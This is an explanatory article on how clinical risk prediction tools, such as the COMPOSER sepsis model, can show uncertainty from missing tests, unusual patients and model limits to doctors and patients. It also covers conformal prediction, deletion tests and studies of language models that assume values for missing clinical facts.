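A patient's predicted risk can change when only the data have changed. If Mr Hall's lactate comes back as 4, his line on the graph will jump from 25% to 65% within the hour, though he may be no sicker than when he arrived. If an old raised result expires and the software replaces it with an average, the line will drop. A rise at least prompts staff to reassess the patient. A drop is more dangerous because it can lead a busy doctor to look elsewhere. The graph should mark when a result arrived, expired or was replaced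 by an estimate, so that staff can tell these changes from a change in the patient.

### Words or numbers

Of the 130 tools, 64 gave a category, such as "high risk", and 33 of those gave a number as well. Only 35 of the articles about these tools explained how the developers had chosen the cut-offs, and in 17 of those the cut-offs were arbitrary. One called any risk below 50% "low". By that standard, Mr Hall would be labelled low risk even in a department that treats patients whose risk is 20% or higher.

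*Inpatient nurses’ preferences and decisions with risk information visualization*, summarised by the American Medical Informatics Association, compared several display formats in a simulated setting. Nurses strongly preferred the numerical probability format and agreed with one another more when they used it. Agreement is useful when one nurse hands over a patient to another, but nurses can also agree on a wrong interpretation.

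A risk estimate should come with a statement of what the number refers to. One of the 130 tools estimates the risk of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. It might show a patient "30.9%, low risk". This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it takes up 31% of their time asleep. "Of 100 patients with the same recorded values, about 31 have sleep apnoea" avoids the confusion. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which expressing an AI tool's uncertainty as a frequency like this helped people rely on the tool more appropriately. Whether the same wording suits patients is a separate question.

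Precision matters less for the explanation of a risk than for the risk itself. Some of the clinicians in Butler's study thought it was enough to know whether a factor's contribution to the score was moderate or high. One physician pointed out that an exact contribution can be useless when nearly all the risk comes from something nobody can change, such as the patient's age.

Words are better than numbers for giving the reason for doubt. The label "low confidence" would fit the predictions for both Mr Hall and the woman with the rare illnesses, leaving their doctors to guess what to do. The labels "lactate not measured" and "few similar patients in the training data" take little more space and lead to different actions.

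### When to show no risk

A tool can also abstain when its uncertainty is high. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that medical models need this option so that staff can collect more data or consult an expert. Four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 lacked it.

It is difficult to choose when a model should abstain. Kompa and colleagues describe one method that assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct prediction, 1 to a wrong one and α to abstaining. If the model predicts the more likely outcome for a patient with risk p, its probability of being wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so it should abstain when that probability exceeds α. If α is 0.1, it abstains for every risk between 10% and 90%.

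That approach makes sense for software that has to answer yes or no. In a tool that reports risks, it would withhold Mr Hall's 65% risk after a lactate of 4, when he clearly needs treatment. A risk of 65% can be well founded even though the outcome is hard to predict.

Abstaining makes more sense when the risk itself is unstable. Kompa and colleagues describe two patients with predicted heart disease risks of 55% and 65%. When they retrained the model on 1,000 resampled datasets, the standard deviation of the risk was about 8 percentage points for one patient and 15 for the other. They suggest flagging the patient with the larger deviation as needing more information before a decision. More information may well help the doctor, but filling gaps in that patient's record would not reduce the 15 points, which come from the limited training sample.

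COMPOSER is the best-documented example of abstention in practice. It condenses a patient's data into a short list of numbers and compares them with two sets of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. A patient doesn't fit a set if no more than 5% of its examples are as unusual as the patient. If the patient fits neither set, the software marks the case "indeterminate" and gives no score. The developers chose the stored examples partly by how much data was missing from them, so a record with many gaps is more likely to fit neither set.

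In tests on records from 515,720 patients at two US hospital systems, COMPOSER made more than six million hourly predictions. It labeled about 20% of the hours for patients without sepsis as indeterminate, compared with 8% of the hours leading up to sepsis. In a typical group of patients with sepsis, only 1.1% were indeterminate for all the hours leading up to it. An indeterminate label is therefore not a sign of sepsis. If 3% of all hours lead up to sepsis, only about 1.2% of the indeterminate hours do.

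In intensive care at the second hospital system, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label with the reduction. COMPOSER's other features, such as the way it handles old results, may explain some of it, because the simpler network lacked those too.

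A case can be labeled indeterminate because someone typed a wrong value, because many results are missing, or because the model has seen few similar patients, and these problems need different responses. One of the developers told Physician's Weekly that the label was like a physician saying "I'm not sure" and waiting for more data. Waiting is reasonable for a patient who has just arrived, but won't help one with a rare combination of illnesses.

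The developers acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest grouping indeterminate cases by how much data is missing and whether the risk is high or low, so that each group could have its own recommendation, such as ordering more laboratory tests. They also suggest that hospitals track the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases. A rise could be a sign of applicability uncertainty, because it could mean that the patients or the way staff record data have changed.

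*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how two emergency departments in San Diego used the sepsis model COMPOSER after adopting it in December 2022. When a patient's score crossed the threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's record saw an alert with the main reasons for it. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts a month each, and chose to notify a doctor immediately for more than half of them.

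Over the next five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% expected from earlier trends (plausible range 9.8% to 13.0%). The study had no control group during those months, and only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. Better awareness of sepsis among staff may also have helped, so the result does not show that abstaining saved lives.

The article describes no separate message for indeterminate cases. If there is none, a nurse who sees no alert can't tell a patient with a low score from one with no score. But an alert for each case would be too much. About one in seven patient-hours in these emergency departments was indeterminate, so a department with 20 patients would have about three such cases at any time, compared with fewer than one false alarm an hour. A label beside the patient's name, with no alert, would be enough.

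Instead of only showing or withholding a score, a system can look for more evidence. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER, from the same group, that does this. When COMPOSER's score falls in a range where alerts are seldom right, a language model considers 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and blood clots in the lungs. This may resolve some doubts without a new test, but the language model's output is also uncertain.

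Only one of the teams behind the 130 tools tested whether an "unsure" output improved decisions, by checking whether it reduced missed cases. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* lists trials of uncertainty displays, and of deliberately suppressing unreliable outputs, among the priorities for research. Until such trials exist, it seems best for a tool not to abstain because of a missing value that staff can measure. Naming the missing test and showing the possible risks gives the doctor more information than showing no prediction. Abstention is better suited to patients whose risk estimate would be unreliable even with a complete record.

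### What the US regulator recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advised developers to tell clinicians what is known and unknown about the patient, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. The advice appears in its 2022 guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which explains which tools are not regulated as medical devices. It was meant to help developers meet one of the conditions set by Congress, that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves.

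The FDA's advice on missing inputs is not binding and prescribes no format, so a small note in a corner of the screen might satisfy it. It also matters less for sepsis alerts, because the 2022 guidance treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, which other rules cover. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. It could not remove the condition that Congress set, but it could change its own advice on missing inputs, so a hospital should ask vendors to show how their tools meet the current text.

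### Three messages

The software can choose a message by checking whether a plausible value for a missing input could move the estimated risk across the treatment threshold, and whether the estimate would still be unreliable if the record were complete. If neither is true, it doesn't need to show a message.

For Mr Hall, whose **test is missing**, the screen could read:

> Sepsis risk is about 25%, and treatment is advised from 20%. Lactate has not been measured. The risk would be about 11% with a lactate of 1, 23% with 2 (borderline) and 65% with 4. Send lactate now. If you suspect shock, do not wait for the result.

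This display should prompt the doctor to take a blood sample. The word "borderline" is a warning that the test may not settle the matter. If the laboratory is closed, the last line should give its opening time and advise the doctor to base the decision on the 25% estimate.

For the woman with the rare illnesses, who is an **unusual patient**:

> The model cannot reliably estimate this patient's sepsis risk because its training data include very few people with this combination of illnesses. All inputs are present and recent, so repeating the measurements will not make the estimate more reliable. Rely on your examination and ask a senior colleague.

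Here the action is a second opinion and close observation. The 20% and its range could stay available behind a click, because many clinicians in LaRocco's survey still wanted to see the options for such a patient.

A third patient might have **both** problems, with the woman's rare illnesses and no lactate result:

> The model cannot give a reliable sepsis risk for this patient. Its training data include very few similar people, and lactate has not been measured. Send lactate for your own assessment. The result will not make the model's estimate reliable. Ask a senior colleague now.

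The doctor should order the lactate test and also treat the risk estimate with caution. A message that mentioned only the missing lactate could lead the doctor to think the estimate would be sound once the result came back. The test is still worth doing, because a raised lactate is useful information about the patient whether or not the model can use it well.

Even short messages add to a crowded screen. An emergency physician in the SepsisLab study said that she already had more than 20 interruptions an hour and that inaccurate alerts became background noise. Another physician liked the prototype but warned against giving too much information at once and suggested presenting it in steps. The first step could show the risk and the reason for doubt, and clinicians who want more could then open the ranges, inputs and trend.

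The two questions will also keep warnings off many patients' screens, because a few inputs often settle the model's recommendation. The messages shouldn't include a warning that is the same for every patient, such as a note that the model overestimates risk at this hospital. Staff would soon stop reading it, and the hospital should correct the model instead.

Software often silences an alert for a fixed time after someone responds. In San Diego, the period was 8 or 12 hours, depending on the response, which is too long for an alert about a missing test. Mr Hall's message should disappear when his lactate result arrives, and return if the sample is lost.

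## Whether and how to tell the patient

The message on Mr Hall's screen is meant for his doctor. Researchers disagree about whether Mr Hall himself should hear that his 25% risk could turn out to be 11% or 65%. Patients now seldom hear more than the single figure. Of 222 tools that estimate the outlook for people with cancer, 90% gave the chance of the outcome as a number, but only 14% gave any sign that the number was uncertain, often just a word such as "about".

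### The case for a single number

Michael Kattan and Thomas Gerds, who wrote a textbook on medical risk prediction, argue against adding a range to the risk. As Riley and colleagues summarise the objection, a risk of 30 in 100 already expresses uncertainty, because nobody knows whether this patient will be one of the 30. If the doctor adds that the 30 might be 20 or 45, the patient also has to think about how uncertain the 30 is. When a decision can't wait, the average risk is the right basis for it, as it was for Mr Hall when the laboratory was closed.

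Kattan once advised doctors to give a range. Slides by Kattan and Cronan, in *Technology and Medical Decision Making*, reproduce a chart from 1998 for men considering surgery for prostate cancer. The doctor finds the predicted percentage, adds and subtracts 10, and tells the patient how many of "100 men exactly like you" should be free of disease after five years. The margin is 10 points for every man, however common or rare his results. For a man with the chart's best prediction, 96%, following the instructions literally gives a range of 86 to 106 men in 100. The objection to giving a range is right in this case, because the range takes up the patient's attention and adds no information about him.

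According to the slides, 17 urologists who made predictions for ten written cases ranked the patients less well than the chart did (0.55 against 0.67 on a measure that works like the AUC). In a later comparison, the model scored 0.81 and the 24 clinicians scored between 0.47 and 0.75. So a patient who hears a wide range, stops believing the model and relies on the doctor's own estimate may be replacing a doubtful number with a worse one. This is a good argument when the model is well tested and the patient is typical, but it is much weaker for the woman with the rare illnesses, because the model has hardly any data on people like her.

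A range might also upset people. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration, which sets standards for materials that help patients choose between treatments, urges caution because this uncertainty "may be psychologically aversive and difficult to understand". Politi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2007 and concluded that reactions depend on the person and on how the doctor explains the uncertainty.

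### What patient groups asked for

Riley and colleagues asked patients and relatives who advise researchers about telling patients how uncertain a prediction is. Members of groups that advised on standards for health datasets generally wanted to know the uncertainty in predictions about themselves. A group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer, wanted doctors to include uncertainty intervals when explaining a choice of treatment.

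One member of that group recalled a consultant giving the family a "70% chance of survival", and now wonders how reliable the figure could have been. The member thought an interval might have changed the treatment, and would at least have helped the family weigh its benefits against its side effects. They called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware that predictions are uncertain. But they accepted that some patients and parents will not want the details, and asked whether precision matters when only one treatment is available.

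An interval would have answered only part of the family's question. If the 70% came from the records of 50 similar patients, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 83%. With 500 patients, it would run from about 66% to 74%. Like the CRASH interval, neither range would show what will happen to this patient. Both also leave out modelling-choice and applicability uncertainty, which Barreñada and colleagues found to be far larger than estimation uncertainty in big samples. A family that hears "66% to 74%" may reasonably think the doctors know the risk precisely.

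People who join advisory groups are also likely to want more information than most patients do. Their views show that some people want it, but not how many do or whether it helps.

Banerji and colleagues argued in 2023 that clinical AI tools must convey the uncertainty of each patient's prediction. Riley and colleagues want every model to calculate this uncertainty, so that a doctor can answer a patient who asks about it, but they do not recommend telling every patient by default. They suggest that a precise, well-calibrated prediction may reassure a patient, while a very imprecise one may justify leaving the model out of the decision. Like Kattan and Gerds, they accept that a range can complicate a consultation unnecessarily, but the two groups disagree about whether the tool should have one available.

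### Do ranges worry people?

Psychologists call the dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. People tend to prefer a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. If patients react to medical risks in the same way, a risk given as a range should feel worse to them than the midpoint given alone.

For *Laypersons' responses to the communication of uncertainty regarding cancer risk estimates*, Paul Han, Klein and colleagues held focus groups with 48 American adults about estimates of colon cancer risk. According to the 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most were more worried by "somewhere between 5% and 13%" than by "9%", though some reacted the other way or saw no difference.

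*Communication of Uncertainty Regarding Individualized Cancer Risk Estimates* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2011) reports two online experiments in which adults aged 40 and over imagined receiving a cancer risk estimate. In the first, a range written as text raised both worry and perceived risk compared with a single figure, while the same range drawn on a bar from 0 to 100% lowered both. In the second, text alone and text with a picture produced no significant difference. Personality also affected the responses. The results support some ambiguity aversion, but they are a weak reason for withholding information because the effect changed direction when the range was drawn.

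Dutch researchers later repeated part of the first experiment with 239 adults aged 45 or over. Half imagined using an online calculator that gave a personal risk, and half read a general risk for the population. Within each half, some saw a risk of 9% and others saw a range of 5% to 13%. Overall, the range had no significant effect on worry or perceived risk. It did raise perceived risk among people who received a personal estimate, and their worry rose slightly, though not significantly. Their average ratings were still low to moderate, and similar to those of people who read the general risk.

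This is the result that matters most for prediction models, because their estimates are personal, but the evidence is modest. The participants were volunteers, 82% of them women, and were imagining someone else's risk. In both countries the range replaced the 9%, so the experiments can't show how people would respond to "9%, and probably between 5% and 13%", the format CRASH uses.

A probability expresses uncertainty to a statistician, but patients may need help to see it. Han, Klein and colleagues (2012), from the same American group, found in *Representing randomness in the communication of individualized cancer risk estimates* that pictures showing the randomness of who gets cancer made people less certain about their risk. A moving picture had the largest effect, and the differences between formats were significant only among less optimistic people. This suggests that the plain percentage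 had not fully conveyed the randomness.

### Do ranges cost trust?

Doctors may also fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. The largest experiments on this used public statistics rather than a patient's own risk. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five, with a total of 5,780 participants. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and some read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the words. Only the fall with the words was statistically significant.

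Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison early in the pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34% or a sentence about uncertainty. The table shows the changes, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

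| Experiments | Change in trust in | With a range | With words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | The number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| | The source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | The number | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| | The source | Not significant | −0.09 |

Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and barely affected trust in its source, while a vague sentence lowered trust more. In a second experiment by Kerr's group, 2,309 people in the UK read about current or forecast COVID-19 deaths. The range did not significantly lower trust in either kind of figure, which is reassuring for predictions about the future. When van der Bles and colleagues put a range in a live BBC News article, 1,531 readers who answered a short survey trusted the figure and the statisticians as much with the range as without it.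 Stating the uncertainty did not raise trust in either of Kerr's experiments, so honesty is a better reason for doing it than winning patients over.

In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, people thought the figure about equally uncertain whether its range was halved or doubled. With nothing to compare it with, readers noticed the range but not its width. This is a serious problem for patients, because only the width distinguishes a solid prediction from a shaky one. A doctor would have to tell the patient that the range is wide and explain what that implies.

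Some medical evidence is less favourable to ranges. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a study about the side effects of an acne drug, in which people seemed less credible when they gave the risk as a range. When the range was fairly narrow, a local family doctor did not lose credibility, but a drug company did. A patient's own doctor may therefore be able to disclose more uncertainty than a website can without losing credibility.

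Leaving uncertainty out can also reduce trust later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022) reports a trial in which participants read an announcement that presented a vaccine's effectiveness as either certain or uncertain. When the vaccine then proved less effective than announced, trust in the government's representative fell less among those who had been told about the uncertainty. The uncertain version combined a range with an explanation, so the trial can't show which part helped. A doctor who quotes a risk of 9% today and 15% after a blood test is in a similar position to that representative.

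### Which doubts a patient can use

The experiments treat uncertainty as a property of a number, with no mention of its source. But the source largely determines what a patient could do about the uncertainty, and therefore how well Kattan and Gerds's objection holds up.

Suppose Ms Reid, an invented patient of 52, would take a statin if her ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke were at least 10%. Her cholesterol has never been measured, and the calculator gives her a risk of 9%. Among people with her other values, three in four have ordinary cholesterol and a risk of 7%, and one in four have high cholesterol and a risk of 15%. If she hears only "9%", she will decline the statin. If she also hears that her cholesterol value is missing, she can choose to have a blood test, which has a one in four chance of changing her mind. She might refuse the test because she dislikes needles or would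 not take a statin in any case, but a doctor who gives her only the 9% makes that choice for her. Telling her about the missing value offers her a test and doesn't require her to interpret a range, so it is useful even though a probability is already uncertain.

The patient has no such choice when the uncertainty comes from the model. The woman with the rare illnesses can use advice about how much weight to give her 20%, and a sentence may do this better than an interval. If every plausible risk leads to the same treatment, or there is only one treatment, the objection holds and the doctor can leave the range out unless the patient asks.

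Disagreement between models is the hardest kind of uncertainty to explain. Kattan and Cronan's slides describe a man with prostate cancer whose chance of success after five years was 68% with surgery, according to one model. For radiotherapy, a method that sorts patients into broad risk groups gave 81%, better than surgery, while a statistical model gave 24%, far worse. The doctor should not simply give him both radiotherapy figures, because checking each method against past patients may show that one is much better. Kattan's evidence favours the statistical model over broad groups. The doctor needs to tell the patient about a disagreement only if such checks can't settle it.

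Research on public messages gives some reason for this caution. Gretton and Mastroianni report that people often react badly to disagreement among experts, but that admitting a known gap in the evidence usually does little harm to trust. A missing blood test resembles a known gap, and disagreement between two risk calculators resembles disagreement between experts. The comparison is loose because most of these studies were about research findings and official advice. Still, it suggests that uncertainty from missing data, which patients can do the most about, may also be the easiest to tell them about.

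### Questions patients ask about a tool

Some tools give their predictions straight to patients, with no doctor to explain them. Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, looked at feedback on OPIS, a public calculator for the chance of having a baby through in-vitro fertilisation (IVF). It gives one example couple a 35.04% chance after one cycle of treatment, and adds that about 35 of 100 such couples would have a baby. Even with both figures, 24% of the 37 patients who left feedback did not understand their results.

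The most common question was whether the prediction still applied to someone with a characteristic that the tool had not asked about, which is a question about model uncertainty. The developers trained the model on 113,873 women, but it has no field for weight or smoking, and its data come from UK treatments between 1999 and 2008. A confidence interval would be narrow for most of these women and would not answer the question. The tool could answer it with a sentence such as "this calculator does not take account of smoking, which can affect the chance of success".

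Sivaprasad and Reiter also built a small decision tree for heart disease to show what a patient might need to hear. It classified two groups of people as low risk, one based on 1,519 past patients and the other on only 19. Yet leaflets for both groups would report the same overall model accuracy of 92%. They propose explaining such differences in text and letting patients ask follow-up questions through a simple dialogue. This approach is still unproven, though they planned to test it with IVF patients.

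Thomassen and colleagues had a similar aim with their effective sample size, which they suggest presenting as a "number of patients like you" because earlier research found that confidence intervals did little to change how people saw their risk and could increase worry. If the range of 6% to 45% for the woman with the rare illnesses is a 95% interval, her doctor could say that her predicted risk is about as reliable as if it came from following 15 people just like her. That is easier to picture than an interval, though it covers only estimation uncertainty.

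### Wording for each kind of doubt

The doctor should give the risk as a natural frequency, such as "9 out of 100 people", and always use a group of 100 so that the patient can compare the numbers. Whole numbers are best, because decimals add little and can make a risk harder to remember. "People with the same answers as you" is more accurate than "people exactly like you", because the tool uses only the information entered.

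The randomised trial in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* suggests that people tend not to separate the quality of evidence from the size of an effect, so a patient might hear "low confidence" as "low risk". Naming the reason for the low confidence avoids this, as in these examples, though nobody has yet tested them with patients.

For Ms Reid, whose **test is missing**:

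> Out of 100 people with the same answers as you, about 9 will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. We haven't measured your cholesterol. If it's ordinary, the number is about 7. If it's high, it's about 15. A blood test would tell us which. Would you like one?

If a **value is out of date**:

> This figure of about 9 people in 100 uses a blood pressure reading from three years ago. If your blood pressure has gone up since then, the figure could be 12 or more. We can measure your blood pressure now.

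For the woman whose model has **few similar patients** in its training data:

> The calculator's best estimate is that 20 out of 100 people like you have sepsis, but it could be as few as 6 or as many as 45. The range is very wide because the calculator was built from the records of very few people with your illnesses. Repeating your tests won't narrow it. I'm going to rely on examining you, and ask a senior colleague to see you too.

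If the **model doesn't fit the local patients**, as with the breast cancer model that underestimated recurrence:

> The calculator estimates that the cancer will come back in 20 of every 100 women. When we checked it on women like our patients here, the cancer came back in about 25 to 45 of every 100 who were given that estimate. I would go by the 25 to 45.

If **good models disagree** and nobody can show which is better:

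> One calculator estimates that 9 in 100 people like you will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and another estimates 12. We can't find out which is right by testing you. Either way, about 90 of those 100 people won't have one.

And for **outcome chance**:

> We now have all your results. Out of 100 people like you, 93 will be fine and 7 won't. Nobody can tell which group you'll be in.

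Few patients need to hear more than one or two of these doubts. A doctor can begin with the single risk and mention a missing test whenever the result could change the patient's choice. The other doubts can wait until the patient asks something like "How sure are you?", unless they are large enough that the patient would be wrong to rely on the number. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026), a paper on drug information, suggests leaving visible empty cells in a standard table where evidence is missing. An online calculator, where the patient has no doctor to ask, could do the same by showing "Cholesterol: not entered" next to the risk it calculated without that value.

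## Checking that the display is accurate and improves decisions

Mr Hall's doctor has no way to tell whether the 11%, 23% and 65% on the screen are right. The hospital can check them against past patients before anyone relies on them. Accurate figures may still not help doctors, so the hospital can then test whether doctors make better decisions when they see them.

### Conformal prediction

Calibration curves show whether predicted risks are right on average, but not whether the ranges around them are. Nobody can observe a patient's true risk, so nobody can check whether it falls inside the range. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by predicting the outcome itself, which staff will eventually learn. It gives a range for a numerical outcome, such as length of stay, and a list of possibilities, called a prediction set, for a diagnosis.

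The usual method works with any model. It needs a calibration set, a group of patients with known outcomes whose data the developers did not use for training.

1. Run the model on each calibration patient and score how far off it was. For a diagnosis, a common score is one minus the probability the model gave to the patient's actual diagnosis.
2. Sort the scores and choose a cut-off that about 90% of them do not exceed. With 99 patients, this is the 90th smallest score.
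3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If new patients come from the same population as the calibration set, their lists will contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. This proportion is called coverage. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its lists will be longer.

A prediction set doesn't replace a treatment threshold. Suppose the set includes any outcome with a probability of at least 30%. Mr Hall's risk of sepsis is 25%, so his set would contain only "no sepsis", although his department treats patients whose risk is 20% or higher.

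### Coverage when a test is missing

A tool can reach 90% coverage overall and still do badly for one group of patients. Suppose 80% of patients have complete records, and their lists contain the right answer 95% of the time. The other 20% have no lactate result, and their lists contain the right answer only 70% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the tool still meets a 90% target.

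Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) prove in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that conformal prediction ranges keep their average coverage when software fills in missing values, whatever the reason for the gaps. But a patient who lacks an important predictor needs a wider range than one who lacks a minor predictor, and the standard method applies the same correction to everyone. In their simulations, coverage fell furthest below 90% when the most important predictor was missing, especially if others were missing too.

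Their remedy is to give the calibration records the same gaps as the new patient's record. If the new patient has no lactate result, the software deletes lactate from the calibration records, fills the gaps in the usual way and calculates the cut-off from those records. They prove that this gives 90% coverage for every combination of missing values, assuming that values are missing completely at random.

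They also tested the method on 28,855 trauma patients, predicting the level of platelets (cells that help blood to clot) on arrival at hospital. The intervals from standard conformal prediction contained the true level for more than 90% of patients overall, but for less than 90% of those with complete records. An overall average can therefore hide poor coverage among patients with complete records, not only among those with missing data.

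Later researchers have tried to drop the assumption about why values are missing. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) presents two more methods whose proof still relies on this assumption, though both also worked in simulations where it did not hold. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) drew several plausible values for each missing one and weighted the calibration patients differently, which extends the guarantee to any reason for missingness. In practice, the result depends on how well the software estimates those weights.

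Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, predicted length of stay from 300 predictors for 2,331 intensive care patients with 50 different combinations of missing values. When they filled the gaps with MICE and flagged the missing values for the software, coverage was 89.0% overall and below 90% for 27 of the 50 combinations. The size of the shortfall is better evidence than that count, because chance alone would put about half the combinations below 90% even if the true coverage were 90% for all of them. The shortfall averaged 4.9 percentage points with MICE and less than 0.5 points with the group's own method, which doesn't fill gaps and produced ranges about as wide. Coverage was still below 85% for a few combinations that hardly ever occurred among the calibration patients.

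A hospital can't check every combination of missing predictors, since even a 13-predictor tool like STRATIFY allows 8,192. But for each important test, it can check coverage among all patients who lack a result. With 50 patients who have no lactate result, the measured coverage could be off by about 8 percentage points either way. With 400, it could be off by about 3.

### Parkinson's disease and kidney disease

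*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal prediction to the records of 3,434 people in a Canadian research network. Of these, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 171 had an atypical form or a related condition, and 410 were healthy. About three-quarters of the entries in a typical record were blank. The researchers set a separate cut-off for each diagnosis so that good results in the large Parkinson's group would not mask failures in the small atypical group.

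| What the software reports | Includes the recorded diagnosis | Includes it for atypical patients | Average number of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely diagnosis | 89.3% | 10.3% | 1 |
| A prediction set | 93.4% | 98.1% | 1.85 |
| Sets combined from 21 analyses with different assumptions about missing data | About 99% | 100% | 2.29 |

The 89.3% in the first row is only modestly better than the 83.1% that would come from diagnosing everyone with Parkinson's. The sets included the correct diagnosis for nearly all the atypical patients. But in the quarter of records with the least useful information, the combined sets named all three possibilities 96.5% of the time. A list of all three can't be wrong, but it doesn't help a doctor choose among them.

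The researchers also tried a rule that produced shorter lists. It included the right answer for 90.7% of healthy people overall, but for only 81.0% of those in the quarter with the least information. Separate cut-offs for each diagnosis did not prevent this failure. The researchers also built a reliability score from six warning signs, including missing information and disagreement between models, but it was worse than the model's confidence alone at identifying which single-diagnosis predictions to trust.

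Coverage can fall sharply when a tool moves to another hospital. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. All five separated sick from healthy patients perfectly in a test on 61 of these patients. On 97 patients from Boston, where 24% had the disease compared with 62.5% in Vellore, the models' AUCs fell to 0.48–0.58. Their coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%, against a target of 90%.

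Seven of the 24 predictors were missing for every Boston patient, so the software filled them in with typical values from Vellore. The prediction sets should have grown larger, but they didn't. The logistic model gave each of the 97 patients a single answer, and 23.7% of the answers were right. Diagnosing every patient with kidney disease would have been equally accurate, because 23.7% of them had it.

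Eniolade also scored the models' readiness on eight criteria, and they got between 2 and 4 of 16 possible points. Every model received two of those points automatically because the code was public. He calls the Boston comparison a stress test rather than a formal validation, and it was a harsh test, with few patients and two very different populations. It can't show how kidney models in general would perform, but it shows that a 90% guarantee from the developers' hospital may mean very little at another.

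### The deletion test

A deletion test shows whether a tool attributes uncertainty to the right source, which good coverage doesn't show. Staff take past patients whose records were complete, run the tool, delete one value, such as lactate, and run it again. Neither the patient nor the model has changed, so only the uncertainty attributed to missing patient data should grow.

Complete records show what risk the model would have given with no data missing, so they can be used to check the tool's missing-data ranges. If the tool gives a 90% range for each of 1,000 patients, about 900 of the complete-record risks should fall inside their ranges. If many fall outside, the ranges are too narrow. If nearly all fall inside, the ranges are probably too wide, and the tool will recommend tests that couldn't change the decision.

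Deleting a test result should leave model uncertainty the same on average, though it can change for an individual. If Mr Hall's lactate was really 1, the model's error has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points with the result present and about 5.5 with it deleted, because the calculation then includes higher lactates, where the same error changes the risk more. If his lactate was really 4, deleting the result reduces the standard deviation from 8.0 to about 5.5. Over many patients, these increases and decreases should cancel out when measured as variances. If model uncertainty rises for nearly everyone, the software is counting missing data as model error, and the display will wrongly show doctors that a blood test can't help.

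Developers can also keep the records complete and refit the model on a tenth of the training patients. The range from the limited training sample should become about three times as wide on the log-odds scale, and the range from missing data should still have zero width.

The neural network that forecast the forces under people's feet would have failed the deletion test, because its stated uncertainty fell when Subramanian hid half of its inputs. SepsisLab's developers also deleted results from past records, but to measure how much accuracy the recommended tests restored.

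When staff check the tool's ranges by deleting a known lactate value, they need to delete everything that came with it, such as the time of the order, earlier results and any score calculated from it, or the tool may still have the information. They should also delete groups of results that tend to be missing together. Even a careful check can't show whether the ranges are right for patients whose lactate staff chose not to measure, so the hospital still needs lactate results from a random sample of those patients.

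### Language models with facts withheld

Deleting information is also a natural way to test language models that suggest diagnoses, because they have no fixed list of predictors and so no blank field to flag. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one kind of information at a time, such as symptoms, laboratory tests or scans, from published cases and found that diagnoses became less accurate. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) instead gave facts gradually to two older models, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1, and their accuracy rose roughly linearly. A trustworthy model's confidence should also rise as facts are added and fall as they are removed.

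The available evidence suggests that language models often fail to recognise when they have too little information to decide. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) separates cases in which the missing facts could change the answer from cases in which they couldn't, as the sepsis tool should do with lactate. Models frequently gave a definite judgement when the answer depended on missing facts and, less often, said they could not decide when they had enough information. The most common mistake, in 102 of the errors examined (81.6%), was to assume a plausible value for the missing item and reason from it. This is silent imputation, which is harder to spot in fluent text than in a database.

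*When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports model overconfidence when clinical information is missing. It removed the correct answer from questions, offered "Insufficient information" as an option, and compared the confidence a model states in words with the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. A hospital should ask a vendor which of these two measures appears on the screen, because a model can write "90% confident" without calculating that figure.

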